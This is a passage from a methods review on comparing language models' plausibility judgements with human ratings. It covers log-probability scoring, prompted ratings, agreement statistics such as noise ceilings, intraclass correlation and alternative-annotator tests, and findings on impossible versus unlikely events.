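Tuning mostly made no difference to accuracy or lowered it slightly, although one might expect training on answers that people like to weaken the effect of reporting bias. The only gain was two points for Mistral on DTFit, and Mistral lost nine points on the animate-animate pairs. Base and tuned models differed mostly on active sentences and did about equally well on passive ones, so tuning seems to have made the scores more sensitive to the form of the sentence.

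The prompts gave much less consistent results. Falcon and MPT performed at chance with all four. These are the figures for Mistral on the animate-animate pairs:

| Method | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log probability | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Sentence choice | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Yes/no question with a definition | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Yes/no question | 0.14 | 0.46 |

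Sentence choice with the tuned model did as well as the base model's log probabilities, within the margin of error (0.82 versus 0.84). But the researchers had to compare several prompts to find the right one for this model. Someone who had tried only the rating prompt would have concluded that base Mistral could not judge the plausibility of sentences about nannies and boys.

The scoring partly explains some of the low figures. In the yes/no test, the model has to answer "Yes" to the plausible sentence and "No" to the other, so random guessing succeeds in 25 per cent of pairs, and a model that always says "Yes" gets 0. That may be why base Mistral scored 0.14. For the ratings, Kauf and colleagues put the chance level at 50 per cent, but they counted ties as failures. Random ratings from 1 to 7 would therefore succeed in 43 per cent of pairs, which is close to base Mistral's 0.46. A weighted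 average would have been a fairer test of the rating prompt because it would rarely produce ties.

### What a prompted answer measures

Hu and Levy found a similar pattern a year earlier in three sizes of Flan-T5, a GPT-3 model and two GPT-3.5 models. They compared probabilities with three prompts in tests of word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Probabilities did at least as well as the prompts in nearly every case. One of the exceptions was in the plausibility test, where the two GPT-3.5 models did relatively well with one of the prompts.

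That prompt asked which word was more likely to come next, "arrow" or "interview". Kauf and colleagues point out that this is a question about text, not events. It therefore tests whether a model can report its own predictions, which isn't what a human rater does. In the grammar tests, prompts worked better when the model saw both sentences than when it judged each separately. Tuned Mistral also did better when choosing between sentences than when judging them one at a time.

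Hu and Levy relate their results to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. They suggest that the probabilities a model gives to sentences reflect its competence, and its answers to prompts reflect its performance. If so, a wrong answer to a prompt does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. The linguist Roni Katzir, whom they cite, disagrees, arguing that more time can help a person correct a slip but doesn't help a language model, so the model's errors show what it doesn't know. That argument is weaker for newer models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. Baghel and colleagues found that more reasoning generally brought models' plausibility judgements closer to people's.

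Song and colleagues tested whether a model's answers about sentences reflect the probabilities it assigns to them. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and 1,048 pairs of sentences that differed in grammaticality. Asking the model and comparing its probabilities were both accurate, but the two methods often disagreed about individual pairs, with a kappa of around 0.25. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random starting point. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models can learn to predict their own behaviour, but only after being trained to do so. Even then, the models failed on some questions about longer answers and had no advantage over other models in predicting whether a hint would change their answer.

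This failure matters less for plausibility than for grammar. Song and colleagues treat sentence probabilities as the true measure of what a model knows about grammar, so a prompted answer that differs from them is suspect. For plausibility, the standard is human ratings, and log probabilities are affected by length, word frequency and reporting bias. A prompted answer that differs from the log probabilities might be closer to the human ratings.

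Model size seems to affect which method works better. In the grammar test of Song and colleagues, models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when scored by probability, while models with 70 billion or more were more accurate when prompted. In the two plausibility studies, the models whose size is public had 7 billion parameters or fewer. The task also matters. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested scalar inferences, such as concluding from "some students passed" that not all of them did. Prompting worked better than using probabilities for nearly all the models, except a few small Flan-T5 models. This may be because a scalar inference goes beyond the sentence's literal meaning, so the probability of the wording doesn't measure it well.

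### Prompted ratings from newer models

Log probabilities have also improved as a measure. Liu and colleagues followed the 2024 study's procedure with newer models and found that, without context, every model gave a higher probability to the plausible sentence in every pair. Their contrasts, such as digging a hole with a fork, are probably easier than ones like a boy tutoring a nanny, so the result doesn't show that the gap on animate-animate pairs has closed.

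The strongest evidence for prompted judgements comes from the four-step sets of Baghel and colleagues. They prompted the model to make the best case that a sentence belonged one step higher and one step lower before choosing a category. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, set to high reasoning, agreed with individual human raters as well as they agreed with each other. Its kappa with people was 0.530, compared with 0.529 between people. With partial credit for close answers, the figures were 0.821 and 0.806.

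Baghel and colleagues also tested whether each model's agreement with people was at most 0.05 below people's agreement with each other. Of six models, only GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed. The models still had trouble with the middle of the scale, and even the best one put only 57 per cent of the "somewhat implausible" sentences in the intended category.

Several teams tested prompted ratings in SemEval-2026 Task 5, a competition that used short stories containing an ambiguous word. In one story, John saves money for an anniversary and promises to give his girlfriend a ring, and the model rates from 1 to 5 how plausible it is that "ring" means a sound. At least five people rated each item. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Wu, Markchom and Liang, 2026) compares several models on 930 test items. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's ratings and the average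 human ratings, which is 1 when the model puts the items in the same order as people do.

| Model | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.134 |
| Ministral 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.472 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.696 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.722 |
| GPT-4o | 0.731 |

All the models received the same prompt. The two small open models did far worse than the OpenAI models, but the newest of these did not do best. The difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o is small enough to be noise. Because the task is about word meanings, these figures only suggest how the models would rate the plausibility of events.

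Thematic fit, or how well a noun suits a role in an event, is closer to event plausibility. Alshemali, Bauer and Marton (2026), in *Uncovering Autoregressive LLM Knowledge of Thematic Fit in Event Representation*, compared scores from prompted models with older human ratings, such as how common it is to use a fork for eating. They either asked for a score directly or first had the model list the properties of the noun and those that the role requires. For tools, the step-by-step version raised GPT-4 Turbo's rank correlation with people from 0.64 to 0.70. It lowered the correlation for two small open models, from 0.33 to 0.29 for Llama 3.2 and from 0.43 to 0.36 for Qwen 2.5. The small models often listed irrelevant properties, and a mistake in an early step led to mistakes in later ones. The researchers estimate from how well people agree with each other that the best possible correlation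 is between the mid-0.60s and mid-0.70s, so GPT-4 Turbo came close to it.

### Scales, labels and examples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on three scales. The tasks included judging how similar two sentences are, how toxic a text is and how good a summary is. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is high only if two sets of ratings match in value as well as order.

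| Scale | Agreement between models and people |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 |

These differences are small, and the best scale varied with the task. For sentence similarity, perhaps the task closest to rating plausibility, the 0 to 100 scale scored highest, at 0.928, compared with 0.905 for the 0 to 5 scale. Li and colleagues did not test a 1 to 7 scale. Their results are a reason to give the model and the human raters the same scale, but not to prefer a particular scale for plausibility.

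A model may give coarse ratings even on a fine scale. Conde and colleagues found that GPT-4o preferred whole numbers even when the prompt allowed decimals, possibly because "4.25" takes more tokens than "4". Wu and colleagues asked for a single whole number, so GPT-5.2's ratings fell on the five points of the scale, while the human averages also fell between them. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) found similar bunching when models rated "if" sentences. A weighted average smooths out the bunching, but it probably doesn't solve another problem. Alshemali and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.1 rarely gave very high or very low scores, and they suspect that this is why it did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

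Researchers can ask a model to rate plausibility in words instead of numbers. Alshemali and colleagues offered five categories from "Unlikely/Impossible" to "Perfect" and converted the answers to numbers afterwards. Using words made little difference for the two GPT models and mostly made the small models worse. *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) sorted the average human ratings into four bands, from not plausible (below 2) to highly plausible (4 and above), and used the bands to guide its models.

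Another option is to keep the numbers and label each one. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) used a scale of impossible, technically possible, plausible, likely and very likely, which separates impossible events from unlikely ones. The study also gave people and models an argument for or against an answer before they rated it, and the arguments swayed both. A model that reasons before it rates may also be swayed by its own arguments.

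Example ratings in the prompt show the model what the ends of the scale mean, as fillers do for human raters. Conde and colleagues asked for concreteness ratings of words and gave three examples of words that would get a 1 and three that would get a 5. They warn that without such examples, a model may use only a narrow range of the scale, such as 2 to 4. They recommend comparing the ratings from prompts with and without examples against human ratings, and adding a definition if the model might not understand the concept.

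Examples are not always the best choice. Wu and colleagues first gave GPT-5.2 five examples, one for each rating, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.635 with people's. The correlation rose to 0.717 when they replaced the examples with rules, such as giving a 1 or 2 if the end of the story contradicts the proposed meaning. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples, because the new prompt also made the model assess each part of the story separately. The human raters had also agreed perfectly on every example, so the examples may not have taught the model much about the middle of the scale.

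### When the provider does not release probabilities

Many commercial models can't be scored with the formulas above, because their providers don't release the probability of a text the researcher supplies. OpenAI stopped releasing these probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted the paper by Hu and Levy. Some services still return the probabilities of the most likely answers, which is enough to compute a weighted average.

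If even those are missing, the researcher can ask the same question many times and average the answers. This requires some randomness in the output, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0 the model nearly always repeats its most likely answer, so repetition adds almost nothing. At 1 it gives each answer about as often as its probability implies, and the average approaches the weighted average. In the "zucchini" example, the answers have a standard deviation of 0.64, so the average would have a standard error of about 0.14 after 20 repetitions and 0.06 after 100. The randomness seems to do little harm to the ratings, since agreement with people changed only slightly when Li and colleagues varied the temperature between 0.1 and 1.0 for two models.

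Each question should go into a new conversation, because earlier answers can influence later ones. For researchers who submit a whole list at once, Conde and colleagues suggest running it in two different orders and correlating the ratings. A correlation below 0.96 probably means that the answers depend on each other, unless the items differ too little for a reliable comparison.

Conde and colleagues recommend an open model for scientific work if its ratings agree well enough with people's, even if a commercial model does slightly better. An open model also gives the researcher the probabilities, and other people can repeat the study exactly. A commercial model can become unavailable, as Alshemali and colleagues found when OpenAI retired the version of GPT-4 Turbo behind their main results before they had finished. They had to run their additional tests on its closest successor.

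## Calculating how far models and people agree

Once every sentence has an average human rating and a model score, the researcher can calculate how well the two agree. The common measures assess different kinds of agreement, so the same model can do well on one and poorly on another.

### Order within pairs and across sentences

The table gives invented ratings from 1 to 7 and invented summed log probabilities for three pairs of sentences.

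| Pair | People: plausible version | People: implausible version | Model: plausible version | Model: implausible version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8 | 1.3 | −20 | −27 |
| B | 6.2 | 3.4 | −31 | −30 |
| C | 5.5 | 1.8 | −45 | −48 |

The model ranks pairs A and C correctly and pair B wrongly, so its pair accuracy is 2/3. Pair accuracy ignores the size of the difference, so missing pair B by one unit counts as much as missing it by ten. It is also imprecise when there are few pairs. With 129 pairs and an accuracy of 0.78, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

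Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores and ratings of all the sentences follow a straight line, regardless of which sentences form a pair. For these six sentences it is about 0.30. Spearman correlation does the same with ranks and is 0.26. Spearman suits log probabilities better in one respect, because ratings can't fall below 1 while log probabilities can keep falling, so the two may not follow a straight line even when they rank the sentences the same way.

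The correlations are low because the human ratings and the model's scores vary for different reasons. About 95 per cent of the variance in the ratings comes from differences between the plausible and implausible sentences within each pair, while about 95 per cent of the variance in the model's scores comes from differences between pairs. The model's scores average −23.5 for pair A and −46.5 for pair C, perhaps because C is longer or has rarer words. As a result, the implausible sentence in A scores far above the plausible sentence in C.

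The researcher can remove these differences by centring each pair, or subtracting the pair's average score from the scores of both sentences. The model's scores become ±3.5 for A, ∓0.5 for B and ±1.5 for C, and the human ratings become ±2.75, ±1.4 and ±1.85. The correlation rises to about 0.85 and now measures whether the model prefers the plausible sentence, with more weight on pairs with large gaps.

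A high correlation after centring doesn't mean that the model distinguishes worse violations from milder ones. A model that scored every plausible sentence 3 units above its partner would reach 0.96 on this example. A better test is to correlate the gaps themselves, here 5.5, 2.8 and 3.7 for people and 7, −1 and 3 for the model. The result is 0.98, but three pairs are far too few to trust it.

Accuracy and correlation also differ in real data. The five models that Kauf and colleagues tested in 2022 ranked 96 per cent of the animate-inanimate pairs correctly on average, but their scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.59. For the animate-animate pairs, the figures were 78 per cent and 0.17.

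### Controlling for frequency and length

Centring needs pairs. A regression can also handle sentences that differ in several ways at once:

score = a + b₁ × implausible + b₂ × frequency + b₃ × length + item effect + error.

The coefficient b₁ estimates how much lower the score is for an implausible sentence than for a plausible one with the same word frequency and length. The item effect gives each item its own baseline, much as centring does.

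Kauf and colleagues fitted such regressions to the human ratings and to each model's scores, after rescaling both. People rated the implausible version of an animate-animate sentence 0.38 lower than the plausible version, and the models scored it 0.07 lower on average. Each model's scores also varied with at least three of five surface properties that had no significant effect on the human ratings: active or passive voice, length, the frequency of the doer, the frequency of the undergoer, and average word frequency.

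The regression can also run the other way and predict human ratings from log probability, frequency and length. The human data then determine how strongly to correct for frequency and length, whereas a mean log probability fixes the correction for length in advance. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) take this approach to judgements of sentence acceptability in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* Because the score is fitted to human ratings, the researcher should measure agreement on sentences that the regression has not used.

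A regression can't separate plausibility from frequency if the two vary together in the materials. If most of the implausible sentences contain rare words, correcting for frequency may also remove part of the plausibility effect.

### The noise ceiling

A correlation of 0.85 may be excellent or mediocre, depending on how noisy the human ratings are. Suppose each sentence has a true plausibility T, the average rating that an unlimited number of raters would give. The average from an actual group is X = T + E, where E is noise unrelated to T. The reliability of X is the share of its variance that comes from T:

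reliability = var(T) / var(X).

A perfect model would produce T exactly. Because E is unrelated to T, the covariance of T and X is simply var(T), so the model's correlation with the human average would be

r(T, X) = var(T) / √(var(T) × var(X)) = √reliability.

The researcher can calculate the noise ceiling from a split-half correlation. *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2024) reports a split-half correlation of 0.943 for one of its sentence sets and describes it as a rough upper bound for models.

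1. The value 0.943 is the reliability of an average over half the raters.
2. The Spearman–Brown formula for twice as many raters gives 2 × 0.943 / (1 + 0.943) = 0.971, the reliability of the full group's average.
3. The square root of 0.971 is 0.985, the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach with that average.

The split-half correlation, 0.943, is lower than the ceiling because each half contains only half the raters, and because both halves contain noise, whereas a model's scores may contain none. Using 0.943 as the ceiling therefore overstates how well a model does. A model that reached it would look perfect but would still miss about 8 per cent of the reliable variance in the ratings.

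The error grows when the ratings are noisier. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) had a median of five ratings per image. Its split-half correlation was 0.356, which gives a reliability of 0.525 and a ceiling of 0.737. A model with a correlation of 0.40 would exceed the raw split-half value but reach little more than half of the ceiling. Some researchers still use the raw value. For example, *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) plots the correlation between human halves as the ceiling for its models.

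*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes one procedure that applies the Spearman–Brown correction to each of many random splits, averages the results and then takes the square root. *SCRIBE* (2026) instead calculated the ceiling from the intraclass correlation and got values within 0.005 of those from split halves.

If a model's ratings vary between runs or prompts, they also contain noise, and the ceiling on the correlation becomes √(human reliability × model reliability). *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this formula for its image models. With a human reliability of 0.971 and a model reliability of 0.90, the ceiling would fall from 0.985 to 0.935.

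The ceiling accounts only for random noise. If most raters misread a sentence in the same way, their mistake counts as part of its true plausibility.

### Strict and extreme raters

Pearson and Spearman correlations can be high even when a model's ratings are far from people's ratings. The next table shows invented ratings of four sentences by people and two models.

| | People | Stricter model | More extreme model |
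|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Sentence 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sentence 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Sentence 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| **Correlation with people** | | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Intraclass correlation with people** | | 0.77 | 0.84 |

Both models rank the sentences in the same order as people do, and both are off by one point on average. The stricter model rates every sentence one point too low, while the more extreme model doubles each sentence's distance from the middle of the scale. These errors have different effects if a researcher keeps only sentences rated at least 5. The researcher would keep sentence 4 using the human ratings, no sentences using the stricter model's ratings, and sentences 3 and 4 using the more extreme model's ratings.

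The mean absolute error is the average distance between the two ratings of a sentence. Li and colleagues divide it by the length of the scale, so that they can compare different scales. On a scale from 1 to 7, an error of one point becomes 0.17. They also use the intraclass correlation, which for one model and the human average over n sentences is

ICC = (M_S − M_E) / (M_S + M_E + (2/n) × (M_R − M_E)).

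M_S measures how much the sentences differ from each other, M_R how much the model's average level differs from the human one, and M_E the variation that remains. For the stricter model, M_S is 3.33, M_R is 2 and M_E is 0, so the result is 3.33 / (3.33 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.77. The measure makes sense only for prompted ratings on the same scale as the human ones, since log probabilities have different units.

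Strictness can also be a separate term in a statistical model of the ratings. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, describes the odds that a rater chooses an answer k rather than the one below it. With a single question per sentence, it is

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − α − τₖ,

where θ is the plausibility of the sentence, α is the severity of the rater, and τₖ is the threshold for answer k. If one rater's severity is one unit higher than another's, the odds of answering 5 rather than 4 about the same sentence fall to 37 per cent of what they were. Extreme raters differ in their thresholds. When these lie close together, a small change in plausibility carries the answer past the middle of the scale.

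Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied this model to ratings of hate speech in social media comments. They compared a scale built only from the ratings of nine language models with one built from human ratings. The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but all nine models attributed hateful features to comments more readily than the median person. On the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds for the models were out of order, so the five answers did not work as steps of a scale. Yet the models agreed well with each other on the violence question, so agreement alone would not have revealed the problem. The models' bias may not run in the same direction for plausibility ratings, but a rank correlation would hide it there too.

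### Comparing whole distributions

A model can match the average rating of a sentence without matching anyone's answer. Suppose again that opinions are split, with ten ratings of 1 and ten of 7. One model always answers 4, and another answers 2 half the time and 6 the other half. Both match the average of 4, but only the second reflects the split.

The earth mover's distance measures this difference. It is the average number of scale points that the answers in one distribution have to move to produce the other. The distance is 3 for the model that always answers 4, and it is 1 for the model whose answers vary. A measure that only counted identical answers would give both models the same score, since neither ever answers 1 or 7.

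Twenty people give only a rough picture of how opinions are distributed, so some of the mismatch between a model's distribution and theirs is due to chance. The distance between two random halves of the raters shows how much, although it is somewhat larger than the distance between two full groups would be, because the halves are smaller. Even if the distributions match, the reasons may differ, because a model can be uncertain about its answer while people with firm opinions disagree with each other.

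### Matching the average or acting as one more rater

Individual raters usually correlate with the average rating well below the noise ceiling. For the sentence set with 30 ratings per sentence and a split-half correlation of 0.943, the Spearman–Brown formula implies a single-rater reliability of 0.52. A typical rater would therefore correlate with the average of the other 29 at about √(0.52 × 0.97) = 0.71, while a perfect model could reach 0.985. A model with a correlation of 0.85 would be well below that ceiling but still closer to the average than most people.

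*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) checked this kind of estimate on 80 raters' judgments of language learners' fluency. The formula predicted a correlation of 0.60 between a single rater and the group, and the measured correlation was 0.62. The ceiling for a perfect model was 0.99.

Another way to express a model's agreement with people is to find how many people's averaged ratings would match the group equally well. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbot answers, a GPT-5 judge correlated with the average of the other participants better than 29 of 36 individuals did. Its ratings were about as close to the group average as the mean of two randomly chosen people. Conde and colleagues suggest that such models capture part of the "wisdom of the crowd". They also warn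 that a high correlation can hide systematic errors, such as GPT-4 rating words with opposite meanings as too similar.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that compares the model with individual people.

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each sentence this person rated, measure how far the person's rating is from those of the remaining raters, and how far the model's rating is from them. The distance is the root mean squared difference.
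3. Calculate the share of sentences on which the model is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. A tie counts for both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

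Suppose the remaining raters gave a sentence 5, 6 and 7, the person left out gave it 4, and the model gave it 6. The model's distance from the remaining raters is 0.82 and the person's is 2.16, so the model wins this sentence. A model that consistently gives ratings that are too low loses sentences in this comparison, although this does not lower its correlation with people.

The margin favours the model because its ratings are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 when the human raters are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.2 when they are experts. With a margin of 0.1 and enough sentences, a model that is closer to the other raters on 47 per cent of the sentences can beat a person who is closer on 53 per cent. Calderon and colleagues also recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

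Passing the test means that the model represents the group at least as well as a typical member does, not that it behaves like a member. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always predicted the average rating would win every comparison with every rater, though no real person rates that way.

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) test whether a language model could pass for a human rater. They replace each person's ratings in turn with the model's and calculate the group's agreement each time, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The model passes only if agreement stays within a margin of the all-human group's, so it fails if it makes the group either much less or much more consistent.

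According to *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), both of these tests require the same people to rate every item, which rules out studies that divide their sentences into lists. The paper's alternative works without a record of who gave which rating. It repeatedly draws a random sample of sentences and three human ratings for each, replaces one of the three with the model's rating, and compares the agreement with and without the model. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10 per cent. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so agreement with the model has to be reliably above 0.56.

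This margin widens as people disagree more, so a model that answers at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. In most cases where a model passed with their default prompt, it made the ratings more consistent than the human ratings alone. This helps if the researcher wants a good estimate of the average. For studies of disagreement, they offer a stricter version, which a model also fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin.

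Baghel and colleagues adapt the alternative annotator test by comparing average kappas. Their version is easier to calculate, but it doesn't show how many raters the model matched or beat, so the average could hide a poor match with one or two of the eight raters.

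## Impossible, unlikely and likely events: the main pattern of agreement and disagreement

Language models released before 2024 nearly always gave a higher probability to a possible event than to an impossible one. They made mistakes much more often when comparing a likely event with one that was unlikely but possible. Kauf and colleagues established this pattern in a study posted in 2022 and published in a journal in 2023. They tested BERT (2018), RoBERTa and GPT-2 (both 2019), GPT-J (2021) and MPT (2023), five open models trained only to predict words.

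### Accuracy on four kinds of pair

The scores were summed log probabilities for the three left-to-right models and pseudo-log-likelihoods for BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives the share of pairs each model got right, with the number of pairs in brackets.

| | Parameters | Animate-inanimate reversals (128) | Animate-animate reversals (129) | DTFit (395) | Arresting-the-criminal set (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
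| BERT | 340 million | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RoBERTa | 355 million | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| MPT | 30 billion | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| **Model average** | | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| **People** | | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On the animate-inanimate pairs, where the reversed event is usually impossible, even the weakest model got 93 per cent right, and MPT and RoBERTa did not differ significantly from people. On the animate-animate pairs, where the reversed event is usually just unlikely, every model did significantly worse than people. Accuracy was lower on these pairs than on the animate-inanimate pairs by an average of 18 points for the models and 5 points for people.

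The human figures are a demanding standard because they average about 23 ratings per sentence. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as assumed earlier, comparing one person's rating of each version would give the right order in about 98 per cent of the animate-inanimate pairs and a little over 80 per cent of the animate-animate ones. The models were therefore roughly as accurate as single human ratings would be. Their errors differ in kind, though, because a single rater's mistakes are partly random and averaging many ratings removes the random part, while a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

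The correlations with human ratings were much lower than one would expect from the accuracies, at 0.59 for the animate-inanimate sentences and 0.17 for the animate-animate ones. For the animate-animate sentences, the scores accounted for about 3 per cent of the variance in the ratings. A researcher could use these models to choose the more plausible of two matched sentences, with some errors, but not to sort a list of sentences about people by plausibility.

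Reversing an animate-inanimate sentence changed scores more than reversing an animate-animate one, about twice as much for the human ratings and about three times as much for the models.

Kauf and colleagues also ran four simpler programs to test how much of this knowledge requires a large model. One was a small neural network trained on a million words. Another counted how strongly a verb is associated with its subject and object in parsed text. The best of the four, the Structured Distributional Model, combines word associations with a large graph, extracted from text, of who does what to what. The four programs got between 66 and 90 per cent of the animate-inanimate pairs right. On the animate-animate pairs, three did no better than chance and the other reached 62 per cent. Quite simple statistics therefore provide much of what a model needs to reject events such as a laptop buying a teacher.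 Large models improved on these programs mainly where both participants are people or animals.

### Why animacy and rare words don't explain the whole gap

Kauf and colleagues used the other two sentence sets to test whether the lower accuracy could be due to the missing animacy cue, the rarer words or the greater difficulty of the animate-animate pairs.

Having two living participants or rare words does not fully explain the models' difficulty with unlikely events. In DTFit, a person acts on a thing, the implausible event is merely unlikely, and the words are more frequent on average than in either kind of reversal. The models averaged 0.89 on it, compared with 0.96 on the laptop pairs, and all five scored significantly below the human 0.99.

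People judged the violations in the arresting-the-criminal set almost as severe as those in the laptop sentences, and its words are the most frequent of any set. Yet the models averaged 0.85, well below their 0.96 on the laptop pairs, so a clear violation was not enough to make a pair easy for them. BERT and MPT each missed four of the 38 pairs, but with so few pairs, neither result differs significantly from a perfect score.

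Together the two sets make it unlikely that animacy or word frequency explains the whole gap, but animacy may still explain the models' success on the impossible sentences. Nearly all the impossible sentences in the study give an inanimate thing a role that requires a living being, and DTFit and the arresting set offer no such cue. The models may have been good at applying this one rule rather than at recognizing impossible events in general. Kauf and colleagues suggest testing sentences that are impossible without breaking such a rule, for example "The man was killed twice".

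The design also compares unlikely and impossible sentences only indirectly, by pairing each with a plausible sentence and comparing results across pairs. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* notes that this shows only an overall tendency to give impossible sentences lower probabilities than unlikely ones, not how often a model would get an individual comparison right.

### How wording enters the scores

Kauf and colleagues measured the influence of wording by correlating the scores of related sentences.

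| Sentences compared | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Active and passive version | 0.96 | 0.79 to 0.93 |
| Versions with near-synonyms | 0.90 | 0.27 to 0.56 |
| Animate-inanimate sentence and its reversal | −0.29 | 0.57 or higher |
| Animate-animate sentence and its reversal | −0.17 (not significant) | up to 0.95 |

A sentence and its reversal contain the same words, so the models tend to score both high or both low. This tendency was weakest for RoBERTa on the animate-inanimate sentences (0.57) and strongest for BERT on the animate-animate ones (0.95). BERT's scores for "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny" so depend almost entirely on the words the two sentences share.

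Kauf and colleagues take the high correlations between active and passive versions as a sign that the models generalize across sentence structure, but a scoring method that ignored word order and only added up the rarity of the words would also give similar scores to "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop was bought by the teacher". BERT had the highest correlation between active and passive versions and the lowest between near-synonyms, as one would expect if it were mostly scoring the words. Better evidence is that the models chose the plausible version of a pair about as often in the passive as in the active, which they could only do by using the order and form of the words.

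The near-synonym result is a bigger problem for treating the scores as knowledge of events. RoBERTa and MPT did best, with a correlation of 0.56 between their scores for sentences that describe the same event in different words, such as a teacher buying a laptop and an instructor buying a computer. At that correlation, one score accounts for less than a third of the variance in the other.

Length lowered the scores of all five models, but the effects of the other surface features in the regressions varied by model. In GPT-2, GPT-J and MPT, scores rose with the frequency of the doer and the undergoer. RoBERTa's scores depended on the average frequency of the words, and both RoBERTa's and BERT's scores depended on whether the sentence was active or passive. In BERT, the coefficient was 0.13 for active or passive voice and 0.04 for swapping the doer and undergoer in an animate-animate sentence,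 so voice, which doesn't change the event, affected the score more than the swap, which does.

The human ratings also showed small effects of this kind. People rated animate-inanimate sentences slightly more extremely in the active voice than in the passive, and in the arresting-the-criminal set their ratings rose a little with the frequency of the doer. The coefficient for frequency was 0.05, against 0.76 for plausibility, and with 38 items the effect may be due to the particular sentences used.

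In the control items, either person could kiss the other. The models, like people, gave similar scores to the two versions of each item. But people rated both versions near the top of the scale, while the models' scores were spread widely. When a model gives two events similar scores, the researcher therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether both events are plausible or neither is.

### The effect of model size

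Kauf and colleagues compared seven left-to-right models of different sizes, from DistilGPT-2 with 82 million parameters to MPT with 30 billion. Even the smallest model had high accuracy on the animate-inanimate pairs. Accuracy on the animate-animate pairs rose steadily with size but did not reach the human level.

Among the three largest models, GPT-J has four times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL and was one point more accurate, a difference well within the margin of error. MPT has five times as many parameters as GPT-J and was nine points more accurate. The models were also trained on different amounts of text (40 gigabytes for GPT-2 XL, 800 for GPT-J and about 1,000 for MPT), so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of data.

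The later study by Kauf and colleagues (2024) allows a somewhat cleaner comparison. The base version of MPT with 7 billion parameters got 71 per cent of the animate-animate pairs right, 13 points less than the version with 30 billion. But Mistral, which also has 7 billion parameters, got 82 per cent right, almost as many as the larger MPT, so training evidently matters as well as size. The figures from the two studies are not strictly comparable, because the later one also counts passive sentences.

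When models of different types are compared, the larger one isn't always better either. BERT and RoBERTa, with fewer than 360 million parameters each, did slightly better on the animate-animate pairs than GPT-2 XL, which has more than four times as many. The two smaller models read the whole sentence when they score a word, which might help them judge who did what to whom, but the differences of three or four points are too small to be sure.

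### Which pairs the models get wrong

Some of the models' errors are understandable because people also rated the two events in the pair as similarly plausible. Kauf and colleagues counted how many of the five models got each pair right and found that fewer models tended to succeed when the gap between the human ratings was small. The correlation was moderate.

Most of the five models failed on 19 pairs of the main set, and 18 of these were animate-animate. They fall into rough groups:

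- **Pairs on which people disagree with the label or barely have a preference.** People slightly preferred an ogre mesmerizing a pixie and a victor emulating a liar to the versions labelled plausible. For a neuroscientist overwhelming a lab assistant, the gap was only 0.03. Six of the 19 pairs are of this kind, with human gaps below 0.1.
- **Pairs with rare words or unusual spelling.** "The milliner adorned the fedora" is the one animate-inanimate pair on the list. A milliner makes hats, and texts seldom mention one. "The lion chased the tour-guide" has a hyphen that most writers would leave out.
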